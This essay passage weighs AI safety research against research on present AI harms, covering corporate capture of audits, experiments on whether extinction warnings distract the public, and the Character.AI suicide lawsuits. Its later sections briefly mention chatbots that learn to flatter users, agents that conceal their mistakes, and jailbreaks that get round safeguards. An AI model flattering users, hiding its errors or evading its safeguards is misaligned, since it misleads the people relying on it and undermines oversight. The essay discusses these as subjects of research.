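Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) make a more specific complaint in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They criticise a 2021 FAccT paper about Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. A team from Northeastern University audited the software for fairness. Pymetrics gave the team money and access to its code, and the team agreed to limit the audit to criteria the company provided. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

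The Northeastern team saw code that outsiders don't normally see, so the public learned something. But a rejected applicant might have wanted to know something that wasn't on the company's list. Young and colleagues think such arrangements are one reason FAccT treats harm as a technical fault in data or models and neglects the people who suffer it.

Something similar happened when Meta worked with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 American election. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the project's official observer called it "independence by permission". During the study period, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the public heard about only later. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while somebody measures the pollution.

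If critics take a lack of company money as evidence that a field is starved, and its presence as evidence that the field is captured, then nothing could count against their claim that the field is undone. They can avoid this problem by naming the research that company money has failed to produce. Young and colleagues do roughly that when they ask for research that starts from the testimony of people whom algorithms have harmed. Such research can be scarce even in a large fairness literature.

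Capture is also an awkward argument against AI safety in particular, because the best evidence of capture concerns AI ethics. In *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Abdalla said that companies see much AI research, "especially in AI ethics", as a way to delay or prevent legislation. The host seemed to agree with much of what he said, although the institute is best known for its warnings about existential risk.

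### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

The claim that AI safety diverts attention from present harms is partly a psychological claim that researchers can test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

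Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five news headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

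In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently change people's views of immediate harms. In the first experiment, they made people slightly more worried about AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the second, they lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. This drop, which would have given the critics some support, didn't appear in the third and largest experiment. People thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

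So a few headlines about extinction don't seem to make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. The effect of years of such headlines is harder to judge. Hoes and Gilardi also measured people's opinions, not institutions' spending. Their main questions let people rate every risk as serious, whereas a grantmaker with one budget or a minister with one bill has to choose.

Readers have drawn conclusions of varying strength from the experiments. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post from the AI safety side, says the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" detract from discussion of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves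 open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The evidence on institutions is mixed. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This is an example of influence, as Loi and colleagues say, but they don't identify a policy on present harms that the Senate dropped as a result. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and only one about AI's effects on society. Yet President Biden's executive order, signed the same week, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. A House of Lords committee then warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital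 Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

Money hasn't obviously moved away from present harms either. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR another $1.1 million a few months after the 2023 statement on extinction, and the larger commitments by groups of foundations came later. The foundations might have given more if nobody had talked about extinction, but they might have given less, since the publicity made AI in general seem more important.

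Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial distraction" for cases where a company funds real research that draws attention away from its product as the cause of a harm. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on obesity and lack of exercise. Most alignment research doesn't fit this description well, because it locates the danger in the product itself, and warning the public that a product might kill everyone is unlikely to protect its reputation.

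Research on misuse fits the comparison with Coca-Cola better, since it attributes harm to users. Strauss and colleagues complain that AI companies' reports on risk deal almost entirely with malicious use, such as fraud, and leave out ordinary commercial uses that may cause as much harm. A company that publishes a lot about criminals and very little about its own design choices would be following Coca-Cola's example, even if unintentionally.

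### Two gaps at once

Even if the critics are right that research on present harms is undone science, it doesn't follow that AI safety research is not. That would follow only if just one of the two could qualify, and no definition of the term includes such a rule. The campaign against chlorine, for example, exposed several gaps in research at the same time.

A critic could defend the rule by saying the fields compete for a fixed amount of money. Where that is true, as it may have been at the breast cancer charity that favoured genetics over environmental causes, doing one kind of research can leave another undone. But Dustin Moskovitz wouldn't necessarily have given his fortune to DAIR if he had never heard of alignment, and the Ford Foundation was never likely to fund agent foundations. Even with a fixed budget, both fields could be underfunded if capabilities research took nearly all of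 the money.

A critic could instead say that AI safety serves the companies and so fails the requirement of broad public benefit. That is a good objection to safety research that mostly makes products easier to sell. It doesn't apply to a study showing that a company should slow down even if its rivals don't, or to an outside inspection of an unreleased model.

A rule that only the most neglected group can have an undone science would also be bad for present-harms research. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the usual focus on immediate harms doesn't adequately describe what AI may do to people in poorer countries. If that is right, the rule would deny the label to researchers who study discrimination in American hiring, because people in poorer countries are more neglected.

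Researchers in both fields also face the same obstacle, which is limited access to data from deployed systems. Checking whether an AI agent conceals its mistakes from users requires much the same records as checking whether it treats them unfairly. Strauss and colleagues say that access to such data would help researchers study bias and detect early signs of "catastrophic jailbreaks", in which users get round a model's safeguards with disastrous results. Loi and colleagues suggest a less direct connection between the fields, in which human rights violations weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against threats to everyone's survival.

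### A teenager and a chatbot

Both fields can claim research on harm to chatbot users. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to one of the chatbots. Other families also sued, and Strauss and colleagues describe allegations that the company designed its chatbots to be addictive and that the chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. A settlement can compensate a family, but it also means no trial will reveal what the company knew. The public learned about the tobacco industry's motives for funding research largely through litigation.

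A researcher who studies present harms would probably start with the teenager and the business. A company that earns more the longer people talk to its product has a reason to make the product hard to leave. An AI safety researcher might start with how the model learned its behavior. People tend to like being agreed with, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter them instead of helping. Its developers didn't intend this, which makes it a modest but real example of a misaligned goal. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had made the model too flattering.

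Both explanations could be true of the same chatbot, but they lead to different studies. A safety researcher can send a model messages from an invented user in distress and count how often it encourages a dangerous plan. This test is quick and cheap, needs no private data, and can be done before release, but it can't show how a real teenager changes over time.

To learn that, researchers would have to follow teenagers for a long time and compare heavy users with similar teenagers who rarely use chatbots. It would be easier to ask some of them to stop for a few weeks and see whether they felt better. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that such experiments can underestimate the harm from social media, because damage that builds up over years may not disappear in a few weeks. The same could easily be true of chatbots.

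Strauss and colleagues found no paper on addiction to AI models or on the relationships people form with them. They may have missed some, because they searched only eleven institutions' work up to March 2025, and their keywords for behaviour included "addictive" and "persuasion" but not "companion", "loneliness" or "self-harm". Researchers have probably done more since then. Still, it is striking that the search found none when the lawsuits had already begun.

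AI safety campaigners have a practical reason to take up the subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, in whose poll existential risk ranked last among people's worries. A critic might suspect such campaigners of using other people's suffering to recruit for their own cause. That suspicion would be less plausible if safety donors also paid for long studies of chatbot users, whether or not the results helped the campaign.

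A parents' group that wanted such a study might find a foundation to pay the researchers, but the foundation couldn't give them the chatbot conversations. Some chatbots let users download their own histories, and volunteers could share these without the company's permission. But the teenagers in the worst trouble are probably the least likely to volunteer.
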